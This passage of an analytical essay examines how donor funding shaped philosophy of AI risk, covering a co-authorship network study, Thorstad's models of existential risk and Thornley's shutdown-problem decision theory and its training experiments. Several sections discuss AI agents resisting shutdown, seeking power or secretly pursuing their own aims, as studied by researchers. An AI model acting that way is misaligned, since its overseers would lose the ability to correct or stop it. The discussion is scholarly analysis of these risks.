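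The grants differ more in what they allow people to do. GPI paid young philosophers to write philosophy for several years. Humanity AI's latest round, which closes on 21 October 2026, offers $10 million in grants of between $75,000 and $1 million, but its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) excludes projects that are mainly research. Humanity AI wants workers, teachers and artists to set the agenda. A critical theorist could use a grant to help a union challenge surveillance at a warehouse, but not to write a book about domination. For that she would normally rely on her university salary, which won't appear in any count of AI grants. Counting grants therefore makes the critical side look less like a research programme than it is.

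Most of the $500 million was promised after GPI had closed. While AI safety was becoming a profession, critical scholars had funders, but they had no institution much like GPI except the Leverhulme Centre.

### A map of who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller's study of conference papers is the main statistical evidence that two communities exist. They compiled 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact". The lists matched too many papers, and in a trial on hand-labelled papers, the ethics list wrongly flagged 56% of those it should have ignored. They therefore had a language model read each title and abstract and remove papers mainly about something else. When they checked 120 of its decisions, the model agreed with each of two human readers at least 90% of the time.

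They then scored each paper by the share of its keywords that came from the safety list, scored each author based on their papers, and linked co-authors. They left out the 78% of the 20,690 authors who had only one paper.

For every 100 co-authorship links between the safety and ethics communities, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Safety authors had 73.5% of their links with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics authors. The overall share of links inside a community, 83.1%, is higher than both because each link between the communities is included in both communities' totals but counted only once in the overall total. If people had chosen co-authors regardless of community, the overall share would have been about 51%.

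Part of the gap comes from the method. Co-authors share their paper's keywords, which help determine the community each is assigned to, so they would tend to get the same label even if nobody cared about the divide. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, but shuffling also removes the similarity that shared keywords create, so the test can't show how much of the 83.1% that similarity explains. The sums also leave no room for the half of authors who used both vocabularies, so the calculation must have either dropped them or put each of them on one side.

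Their finding about bridges needs similar care. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, but they still lie on 52.9% when the labels are shuffled. Well-connected people are in the middle of most networks, whatever the subject, so the 58% figure is weak evidence that a few people hold this field together.

The stronger evidence for a divide is the share of author pairs connected by a chain of five links or fewer. That share is 16.9% for pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. It is 23.6% for two safety authors but only 15.0% for two ethics authors, so an ethics author is, on average, slightly more likely to be this closely connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. The safety authors seem to form a fairly tight community, while the ethics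 authors are a looser collection of people who study bias, privacy, law and work.

Roytburg and Miller blame the divide partly on separate funding streams, but they collected no data on funding. They also studied machine learning conferences, so they missed most philosophers, who publish in journals, and many safety researchers, who don't publish at conferences. The AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at such venues. Transformer reports that some didn't know how to write the papers, some were too busy, and some said, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A community whose members talk mainly to their existing colleagues can exclude outsiders without rejecting any applications.

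### Philosophy departments before the AI money

Analytic philosophers ran most English-speaking departments long before anyone paid them to think about AI. Tim Crane, quoted by Daily Nous, thinks the reasons for their success must be "largely historical, rather than philosophical". In a 2017 paper, Joel Katzav and Krist Vaesen examined the contents and editors of the *Philosophical Review*, a leading American journal. They argued that American philosophy was very diverse before the 1950s, and that analytic philosophy came to dominate it at least partly because the journal's editors promoted it. Control of a journal matters because philosophers get jobs by publishing, and those who get them train students and referee the next generation's papers.

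In 2019 Vaesen and Katzav made a similar argument about money. Logical empiricists helped to shape the policies of the US National Science Foundation's programme for the history and philosophy of science. The logical empiricists were analytic philosophers who wanted the philosophy of science to stay out of moral and political questions. Vaesen and Katzav concluded that the programme was one reason most American philosophers of science stopped asking such questions.

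An obvious objection is that editors and grant committees promote work they think is good, so someone who believes the analytic papers were better will attribute the same record to quality. Katzav and Vaesen claim only to have found part of the explanation, and they can show that a small number of editors had a lot of influence without settling which papers were better.

If they are right, the profession was already lopsided when AI donors arrived. Pablo Contreras Kallens and colleagues clustered 127 philosophy programmes and found only 15 that were continental in the core sense. A funder who hired one graduate from each of ten random programmes would have about a 27% chance of getting nobody from those 15. Even a donor with no preference could easily have ended up without a continental philosopher, and one who wanted specialists in population ethics almost certainly would have.

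On this explanation, the donors did not create the imbalance, though they may have added to it. The explanation also gives critical theorists a precedent. If editors and a government agency helped make one style of philosophy dominant in the 1950s, it is not a conspiracy theory to say that Silicon Valley money can build a field's authority.

One anecdote from the Daily Nous comment thread suggests that other disciplines leave out analytic philosophers as well. A philosopher recalled assigning his business ethics students a well-known paper on sweatshop labour. Some of them had already taken a class on the subject, taught, he thought, by a geographer, with no applied ethics on the reading list. The geographer had apparently assumed that sweatshops were wrong and assigned work on neoliberalism instead.

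### Who would have applied

Critical scholars may also have stayed away by choice. Many of them reject the premise that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or think that talking about it does harm. Roytburg and Miller use the name "Distraction Argument" for the claim that worry about unlikely future disasters diverts money, talent and attention from people AI is already harming, and so delays justice for them. Anyone who believes this has a principled reason to turn down a fellowship from an organisation devoted to preventing AI catastrophe.

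If the funders are separate, the Distraction Argument is weaker as a claim about money. Had Moskovitz not funded GPI, he probably would not have given the money to DAIR instead. The argument still applies to talent and attention, because a graduate student can write only one thesis and a legislator can read only so many briefings.

Telling self-selection from exclusion requires knowing who applied. Suppose a fellowship accepts 5% of applicants from every tradition. If ten critical theorists apply, the chance that none gets a place is about 60%. If a hundred apply, it is about 0.6%. The absence of critical theorists from a list of fellows would therefore be strong evidence of exclusion only if many had applied. Funders seldom publish the names of people they turned down, let alone sort them by philosophical tradition.

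Applicant numbers wouldn't fully distinguish self-selection from selection by funders, because the wording of an advertisement affects who applies. A critical theorist who decided not to apply after reading the Center for AI Safety's request for "rigorous conceptual analysis" would count as self-selected, even though the Center's wording had discouraged them. A decision theorist might likewise be discouraged by Humanity AI's (2026) request for projects in which communities define the goals.

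David Thorstad at GPI and some of the Center for AI Safety's fellows got their positions despite doubting the premise. But they were analytic philosophers, and they presented their objections as numbered premises and formal models. This counts somewhat against the self-selection explanation, because it suggests that an unfamiliar style was a bigger obstacle than disbelief. But analytic sceptics may also be more willing than other sceptics to spend years on arguments they think are wrong.

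### Money that reaches the AI companies

Critics can reasonably reply that separate funding still matters if only one side's funding brings access to the people who build AI. A philosopher with a secure salary in Edinburgh has lost no money to a philosopher at GPI, but she may have much less chance of influencing what a company does with its next model.

Transformer describes how closely AI risk donors, nonprofits and companies are connected. Donors close to effective altruism pay for programmes such as MATS and ARENA, which train people for alignment research. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, has hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety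 at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In San Francisco and Berkeley, many of these people are also friends, housemates or partners.

By contrast, most of the organisations in Humanity AI's first round work from outside the companies, as journalists, civil liberties advocates or representatives of workers and students. The Partnership on AI is an exception, since its participants include companies as well as academics and campaigners. BRAID also arranges for its fellows to work on problems that firms and public bodies bring to them. Outsiders have the advantage that they can press for laws, which an AI company can't ignore as it could a philosopher on its own staff. The Center for Democracy and Technology received its $500,000 partly to influence legislation and regulation.

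AI risk donors built their own training programmes and nonprofits because hardly anyone else would, so they did not take over a route that others had been using. Krueger told Transformer that until fairly recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", and US federal agencies still have little interest in funding it. Critical theorists can accept this history and still object that people who want to work on the safety of advanced models now often have to go through institutions supported by one small group of donors.

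The reply is weaker as a point about philosophy. Most of the $205 million was not for philosophers, and METR's staff test models rather than study population ethics. The connections show that the donors could reach the companies, but not that the decision theorists those donors funded also gained access.

Separation may also harm the safety community. Transformer quotes researchers who compare recent work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts to teach apes language about 50 years ago. Those scientists badly wanted the apes to talk, and they read too much into the animals' behaviour. The critics say that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon, and who may be making the same mistake. A sceptical philosopher or anthropologist would be useful in that group, but probably has a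 different funder, attends different conferences and lacks access to the models.

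## Whether the funding shaped what philosophers concluded

Donors could have influenced what philosophers concluded, which questions they worked on, or who had a career in philosophy at all. If a young philosopher paid by a longtermist donor argues that longtermism is false, the donor plainly didn't determine her conclusion. But she might have written about prisons if the job had been about prisons, and another philosopher who did write about prisons may have left for law for lack of a job.

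The evidence is best on conclusions, and most of it counts against the critics.

### Thorstad's model of persistent risk

David Thorstad was a research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) while Open Philanthropy was paying for much of its work. GPI published his working paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), in which he argued that preventing extinction may be worth far less than longtermists think. He developed the argument in *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023), which appeared in a leading journal, *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

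Many longtermists believe both that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second, although it seems to support it, since people usually do more about likely dangers than unlikely ones.

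His starting point is a model by Ord, himself a prominent longtermist, and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life is worth the same amount, v. The chance of extinction is r in every century, and nothing of value happens afterwards. Humanity survives the first i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is a geometric series:

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

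Now suppose that safety work removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. If humanity does survive it, this century and the expected future after it are together worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The work therefore adds:

fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk makes safety work more likely to save humanity but shortens the future it saves in the same proportion. The fraction of this century's risk that the work removes, f, can't be more than 1, so the work can add at most one century's worth of value.

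If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises that to 0.82/0.2 = 4.1. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth also adds 0.1 of a century.

A tenth of a century is still worth a great deal if ten billion people live in each century. But Thorstad's model narrows the gap between saving 2,000 people from malaria and cutting the probability of extinction by one in ten million. With 100 trillion future people, the cut was worth 10 million lives in expectation, 5,000 times as many as the malaria option would save. In the model, with a 20% risk in every century, it is worth 5,000 lives, or 2.5 times as many. At a 50% risk, the two options would be equal.

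Later centuries may be richer or more populous. If the nth century is worth n times as much as the present one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half of a present century. If it is worth n² times as much, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. At a risk of 0.2%, the cut is worth 50 centuries under the first assumption and 49,950 under the second, so only people who think the risk is already low can use growth to argue that the cut has astronomical value. *High risk, low reward* also considers a 10% cut that lasts for every century to come. At a 20% risk, this adds only five-ninths of a century.

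### If the danger passes

Longtermists can reasonably reply that the risk may not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between learning to destroy themselves and learning to control that power. If the risk then becomes very low, helping humanity survive that period saves an enormous future.

Thorstad adds this to the model. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries, counting this one, and the risk then falls to s per century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth:

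fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than v. The second is the value of the safe future multiplied by the chance that the work saves humanity and that humanity then survives the remaining dangerous centuries. The table shows the total, in centuries, for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
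|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The text of the 2022 paper gives 160 centuries for a two-century danger and a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table give 16.)

If the risk fell to one in a million after two centuries of danger, the figure would be about 16,000. Longtermists can justify their largest estimates only if the future is roughly that safe. At a constant 20% risk per century, humanity's chance of lasting 100 centuries is about one in five billion.

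The disagreement is therefore about why the risk would fall so far and so soon. Thorstad examines three reasons and finds none strong enough. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how this would cut the risk a thousandfold. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes over the next century at only one in ten thousand. A hostile AI that had taken over the Earth could probably also reach Mars.

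The third reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose paper GPI also published. He argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for a time of perils, but he objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people worried about extinction blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can deflect one towards it. And countries tend to underinvest in protection that benefits everyone.

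In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other threat. This is a significant gap, because people who expect very powerful AI soon are the most likely to believe this kind of thing. In a later paper, he disputes the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence, but that is only one route to such an authority.

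He also concedes that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough that its benefits to people alive today justify it. Open Philanthropy could therefore have accepted his entire argument and kept its AI programme. His dissent was less of a threat to the funder's work than it looks, though it still challenged a premise that many of his colleagues' papers relied on.

### Other dissent on GPI's list

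Thorstad wrote several more critical papers. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), another GPI working paper, disputes how longtermists calculate the value of reducing risk. They sometimes state the reduction as a change in humanity's total risk over an immense period, which makes a large achievement sound small. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a million centuries requires an average risk below about one in 70,000 per century. They may also ignore background risk, although preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow. And they neglect population dynamics, assuming that future people will fill whatever space is available, although birth rates have been falling in most of the world. The journal *Ethics* published a later version, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024). His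 paper "The Scope of Longtermism" argues that strong longtermism holds for fewer decisions than its defenders suppose.

The Global Priorities Institute also lists work by his colleagues that is awkward for longtermists. Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness" concludes that no compelling decision theory both takes our uncertainty about the long run seriously and supports effective altruists' usual priorities. His "Staking Our Future" questions whether people ought to help the far future just because doing so would be best. Hayden Wilkinson published "In Defence of Fanaticism", and Jacob Barrett answered with "In Defence of Moderation". The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden wrote "Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models".

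GPI was open about all of this. When Thorstad's main paper was about to appear in the journal, GPI posted a short summary of it on the Effective Altruism Forum (Harris 2023, *Summary*). Thorstad also co-edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Barrett and Hilary Greaves, one of longtermism's main defenders.

The criticism did not end David Thorstad's career either. He was an assistant professor by September 2023, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). Bio(un)ethical's podcast interview *David Thorstad* still describes him as a senior research affiliate of GPI. *Blog update reflective altruism* explains that while at the institute he had started a blog about views and practices in effective altruism that he disliked. He had already secured the Vanderbilt job when he wrote that post. The 2022 paper is better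 evidence that a GPI researcher could safely disagree, because it came out more than a year before he moved.

This makes it very unlikely that GPI required its staff to defend longtermism. A milder influence is harder to rule out. If donors' views made each researcher slightly more favourable to longtermism, a few determined sceptics would still publish, and nobody would know about the papers that others decided not to write.

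Thorstad's papers also can't show whether GPI would have welcomed a different kind of philosophy. In *High risk, low reward* he keeps standard expected utility theory and allows for population ethics that count every future life, so that he can meet his opponents on their "own turf". This is a sensible way to persuade them, but a critical theorist who thought that nobody should assign a numerical value to a century of human life would have had no use for the model.

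### Cremer and Kemp's account of warnings

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the "techno-utopian approach" that they argue dominates research on human extinction. This approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should produce as much wellbeing as possible) and strong longtermism. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, both of which had backing from AI risk donors.

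Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that hardly anyone holds these views. In a survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are a small subset of those. They also point out that because Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes failing to reach technological maturity, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from whether that would be bad, and to let a much wider range of people decide which risks to take.

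Cremer and Kemp list some of the funding in a footnote. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute and $196 million to work on risks from AI. They are suitably cautious about its influence, saying only that the techno-utopian worldview "appears to resonate with key funders". Bostrom published his founding papers in 2002 and 2003, well before most of this money arrived, so the donors can't have produced his conclusions, although they could have helped spread them.

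Cremer described the reaction in a Vox article, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). Some effective altruists urged her and Kemp not to publish, fearing that the paper would put off donors and that the institutes they worked for might close. Others privately told her of doubts they didn't feel able to voice. The Future of Humanity Institute did close in 2024, but that followed a long dispute with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising.

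This is the most direct evidence that money discouraged criticism. It is one author's account of what unnamed people said, and the people she describes were worried about how donors would react. That worry can keep a junior researcher quiet even if no donor makes a threat. Cremer and Kemp published anyway, so the warnings didn't change their conclusions, but they may have changed the conclusions of more cautious colleagues.

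Effective altruists disagreed about how seriously to take the complaint. When Griffes (2023) shared the Vox article on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter JWS found "some very legitimate concerns" and a few potshots in it, and hoped Cremer would keep engaging with the movement. Others think effective altruism is unusually open to criticism and regard this case as an exception. Some critics have replied anonymously that few examples are public because people fear losing their funding. Another forum post, *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?*, expresses surprise that Cremer's proposed reforms, such as protection for whistleblowers, had been discussed so little in public.

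Two cases are too few to show that the movement tolerated Thorstad because he used its methods and resisted Cremer and Kemp because they didn't. Cremer and Kemp also called their own field elitist and named its donors, which is more likely to provoke a dispute than a mathematical argument is.

### Influence on questions and careers

Donors' influence on which questions philosophers study is much easier to establish than their influence on conclusions. The Center for AI Safety's fellowship existed to get philosophers to work on AI, and Elliott Thornley, for example, moved to AI from population ethics.

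The case of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is less clear. GPI reported that by the end of 2018 it had hired its first postdocs and settled on longtermism as its initial focus, before Open Philanthropy listed research on the long-run future as a reason for funding it. This order suggests that GPI chose the topic first. But people at GPI knew that Open Philanthropy already cared about catastrophes, and Open Philanthropy knew what GPI's founders were interested in, so neither needed to give the other instructions.

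Thorstad thinks donors strongly influence what gets attention. In a blog post shared on the Effective Altruism Forum (Jacobine 2024, *Billionaire philanthropy*), he argues that philanthropists find it hard to criticise the systems that made them rich, and tend to apply the methods of their own industries to unrelated problems. He suggests this may explain why effective altruists have responded so coolly to critics of capitalism.

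The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that this attributes psychological motives to people who simply disagree. He thinks the critics assume that anti-capitalist politics are correct and then look for a bias in anyone who doubts it. One could just as easily say that Thorstad, a humanities professor, is under social pressure to disparage billionaires.

Another commenter, Jason, suggested asking about conflicts of interest instead, and said they matter more in some activities than in others. Nobody worries about a chess player's motives, because anyone can check the moves. A politician's interests matter because he may vote on secret information. Jason placed academic philosophy close to chess, and billionaire philanthropy somewhere between chess and politics.

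The funding's effect on philosophers' conclusions seems to need separate treatment from its effect on which questions they studied. Anyone who suspects that a donor's money influenced a proof can check the proof, but nobody outside the foundation can check why it funded ten people to work on extinction and none to work on domination, because the rejected proposals and most of the reasoning are private.

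Donors' influence on topics doesn't always go the way critics of capitalism would predict. David Mathers, also commenting on Thorstad's post, recalled that Open Philanthropy spent money on reducing mass incarceration when most effective altruists weren't particularly interested in it.

The influence on careers is almost as obvious, since a salary allows somebody to stay in philosophy. By late 2021 GPI had 15 full-time researchers across its disciplines. Its pre-doctoral training programme for economists sent 14 people on to universities such as Stanford, MIT and Chicago. But the institute also employed at least one prominent sceptic, Thorstad, before he got a permanent job.

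Dependence on a few donors also makes careers insecure. The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the crypto exchange FTX, had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, according to Crary (2023). When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, people who were counting on its money had to look elsewhere, however good their arguments were.

### Evidence that could settle the question

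For careers, the records of rejected applicants that funders seldom publish would help most.

The best test of whether funding changed philosophers' conclusions would compare those who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar at the start, so if the winners were much more sympathetic to longtermism five years later, the money would be a likely cause. But there are very few people to compare. Even if 20 of 40 winners accepted longtermism and only 12 of 40 near misses did, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 15, and GPI and the Center for AI Safety together probably never had 40 philosophers who only just got in. Interviews with the same people before and after a grant might reveal more.

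GPI's closure offers another test. Whether its philosophers keep writing about the far future on ordinary university salaries will suggest whether the subject interested them or they wrote about it because of the funding. Thorstad has kept writing about longtermism at Vanderbilt and is as critical of it as he was at GPI. Adam Bales's choice of topics will be harder to interpret, because he now works at Google DeepMind, which has its own reasons for paying a philosopher to think about AI.

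## Whether formal philosophy shaped technical safety work

Funders of philosophical work on AI risk presumably hope that AI developers will use the results. Decision theory has the best claim to have influenced technical work. It gave AI safety researchers their account of how a very capable agent would behave and, more recently, a method for training agents to let people switch them off. But that account predates the grants, and some of the philosophers who received them have been arguing against it.

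### From money pumps to expected utility

Suppose an AI agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. It has a banana. A trader offers it an apple for the banana and a penny, and it accepts. For another penny it swaps the apple for a cherry, and for a third it swaps the cherry for a banana. It has a banana again but is three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the process. Philosophers call this a money pump. Transitive preferences can't form a circle like this, so an agent that had them would refuse at least one of the swaps.

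Transitivity is one of four axioms in a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Completeness requires that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Independence requires that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles not change which one the agent prefers. Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, you can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

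Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that an agent who violates the axioms is open to a sure loss. The argument about AI adds the prediction that very capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility, because their developers, their competitors or the agents themselves will get rid of wasteful habits as they become more capable. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued along these lines in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the idea popular among people worried about AI. The argument also seemed to imply that agents would resist being shut down, since an agent with almost any goal achieves more of it by staying switched on.

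That last step needs a further assumption. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that a utility function can assign numbers to entire histories of the world. A robot that only twitches then counts as maximising expected utility, because you can give the highest number to the history in which it twitches. The theorem doesn't imply that an agent will want money or survival unless you also assume that its utility depends on something like profits or paperclips.

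### The completeness axiom

Completeness is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose a graduate can't choose between a job in an orchestra and a job at a law firm. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year from the law firm would lead her to choose it, but it probably wouldn't. She lacks a preference between the jobs, which is different from valuing them equally.

Somebody could try to money-pump the graduate. She would start with the law job at the higher salary, swap it for the orchestra job, and then swap that for the law job at the lower salary, which would leave her £100 a year worse off. But the agent with the fruit preferred every swap it made, whereas she could refuse either of hers without going against any preference. She can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the law job at the higher salary, she can keep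 the orchestra job, but she won't swap it for the law job at the lower salary.

Elliott Thornley's "There are No Coherence Theorems" used this point to argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses by following a sensible rule, so avoiding them doesn't force it to maximise expected utility. A defender of the old argument can reply that the rule gradually fills in the gaps in the agent's preferences. Once the graduate has given up the higher salary for the orchestra, she behaves as if she preferred the orchestra to the lower salary, and after enough choices like this she might look much like an agent with complete preferences. How many gaps remain depends on which choices she faces, and the axioms don't determine that.

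### Objections from Bales and Zhi-Xuan

In "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?" (2023), Adam Bales set out the argument in detail and concluded that it fails. Advanced AI may well avoid exploitation, but it could do so without the perfectly ordered preferences that the theorem requires. The agent with the fruit may never meet the trader, or it may notice after one round that it has lost three pence and stop trading. Fixing its preferences could easily cost the developer more than that. Bales still thought that understanding why the argument fails helps with modelling advanced systems.

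In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton criticize the "preferentist" view that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying them as fully as possible, and that AI systems should satisfy them on people's behalf. They object that a ranking of options leaves out much of what people mean by values such as kindness, and that a single scale hides cases in which people can't compare the values at stake. Expected utility theory also doesn't restrict which preferences are acceptable, so a consistent sadist satisfies every axiom. They would rather align each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated.

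### Rational choice theory in engineering

This complaint has practical importance because AI companies have trained chatbots on a version of rational choice theory. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The usual formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

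Here r(A) is the score that the reward model gives to answer A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Every answer gets a single number, so the predicted preferences are complete and transitive whatever the raters think. Suppose a third of the raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, as in the fruit example. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which hides a disagreement the developer might want to know about.

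The Bradley-Terry formula is probably the most widely used piece of rational choice theory in AI, and donors had nothing to do with it. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952.

Computer scientists have also used decision theory to study oversight. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley analysed a robot that is unsure what its user wants. Suppose the robot estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot first proposes the plan and lets her switch the robot off, she will do so when the plan is bad, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working. It has no such reason if it is certain of what she wants, or if its goal is something other than serving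 her.

Others have tried to prove that agents will tend to avoid shutdown. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár of DeepMind, building on work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, assume roughly that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the right behaviour in training, then describe unfamiliar situations in which most of these functions favour staying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this assumption implausible. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if it never met one in training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues, against Turner and colleagues, that facts about most of the values an agent might have had reveal little about what it will do with the values it has. In these exchanges philosophers are responding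 to computer scientists, which is poor evidence that philosophy influenced the technical work.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley's work on shutdown is the clearest case of a philosopher's decision theory being turned into engineering. He defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The shutdown problem*, he looks for preferences that would remove an agent's motive to resist shutdown, because the means it could use to resist, such as web browsing, text channels and robot limbs, also make it useful.

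A theorem Thornley published in 2024 concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, stop people from pressing it, or press it itself. Under six assumptions about how the agent forms preferences and plans ahead, it reliably blocks the button if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and reliably presses it if it prefers what it expects from shutting down. People can therefore trust it with the button only if it has no preference either way. If its preferences are complete, it must be exactly indifferent, and the slightest improvement to either option would give it a preference. An agent that lacks a preference altogether, like the graduate, isn't so easily swayed. Thornley wants to build this kind of gap into machines, although money-pump arguments treat it as a defect.

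Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, compare this idea with earlier proposals and find a difficulty in each.

| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The agent thinks shutdown is impossible | It may discover the truth, or acquire other false beliefs that make it less capable |
| Utility indifference | A correcting term keeps shutdown and staying on equally valuable | The agent has no incentive to keep its off switch in order |
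| Shutdown-seeking | The agent wants to shut down and works in order to do so | It may misbehave so that people switch it off |
| Uncertainty about goals | The agent treats a press of the button as evidence of what people want | It must already have the goal of serving them |
| Timer | The agent prefers to shut down after a set period | No period may be both long enough to be useful and short enough to be safe |

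Thorstad doubts that the theorem describes the case people are worried about. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds in the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running and yet stop on request. The request is evidence that something is going wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent to ignoring it. Thornley has argued that it would be hard to create an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes disobeys, as his dog does, is still very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

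This is a fair objection to using the theorem alone as evidence of catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about machines. Nobody would make the same remark about a tiger, because tigers, unlike dogs, were not bred over thousands of years to live with people.

### Preferences between lifetimes of the same length

A trajectory is one complete course of events from when an agent starts until it shuts down. Thornley wants agents to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Such an agent would rather earn £20 than £10 in a week-long run, but has no preference between earning £10 in one week and £20 in two. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

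An agent in the real world rarely gets to choose exactly how long it will run, and has to choose between gambles. In Thornley (2025), *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, he proves that his condition, together with some others, implies a particular way of comparing them. For each possible lifetime, the agent works out how well a gamble would turn out if it lasted that long. It then adds up the results without multiplying them by the probability of each lifetime:

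score(X) = Σ u(X | l)

Here l ranges over the possible lifetimes, which must be the same for both gambles, and u(X | l) is the expected utility of gamble X given lifetime l. Suppose the agent can leave the button alone or give up one unit of value to delay shutdown.

| | If it runs for one week | If it runs for two weeks | Ordinary expected value | Thornley's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 units (90% likely) | 20 units (10% likely) | 11 | 30 |
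| Pay to delay shutdown | 9 units (10% likely) | 19 units (90% likely) | 18 | 28 |

An ordinary maximiser pays, because 18 is more than 11. Thornley's agent doesn't pay, because paying leaves it one unit worse off whether it runs for one week or two, and it gives no weight to making the second week more likely. It acts roughly as you might if you were certain that you couldn't change when you would die.

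The result depends on delay lowering the score. Otherwise, both options would score 30 and the agent might choose either. Ignoring probabilities could also lead the agent to give up a lot in a likely lifetime for slightly more in a very unlikely one. Designers can reduce this problem by measuring value on a smaller scale for unlikely lifetimes.

### Training and tests

Thornley and his co-authors train agents with small grids that contain coins. A run ends after a fixed number of moves, but the agent can step on a button that delays the end. They call their reward function DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The reward for a coin of value c is:

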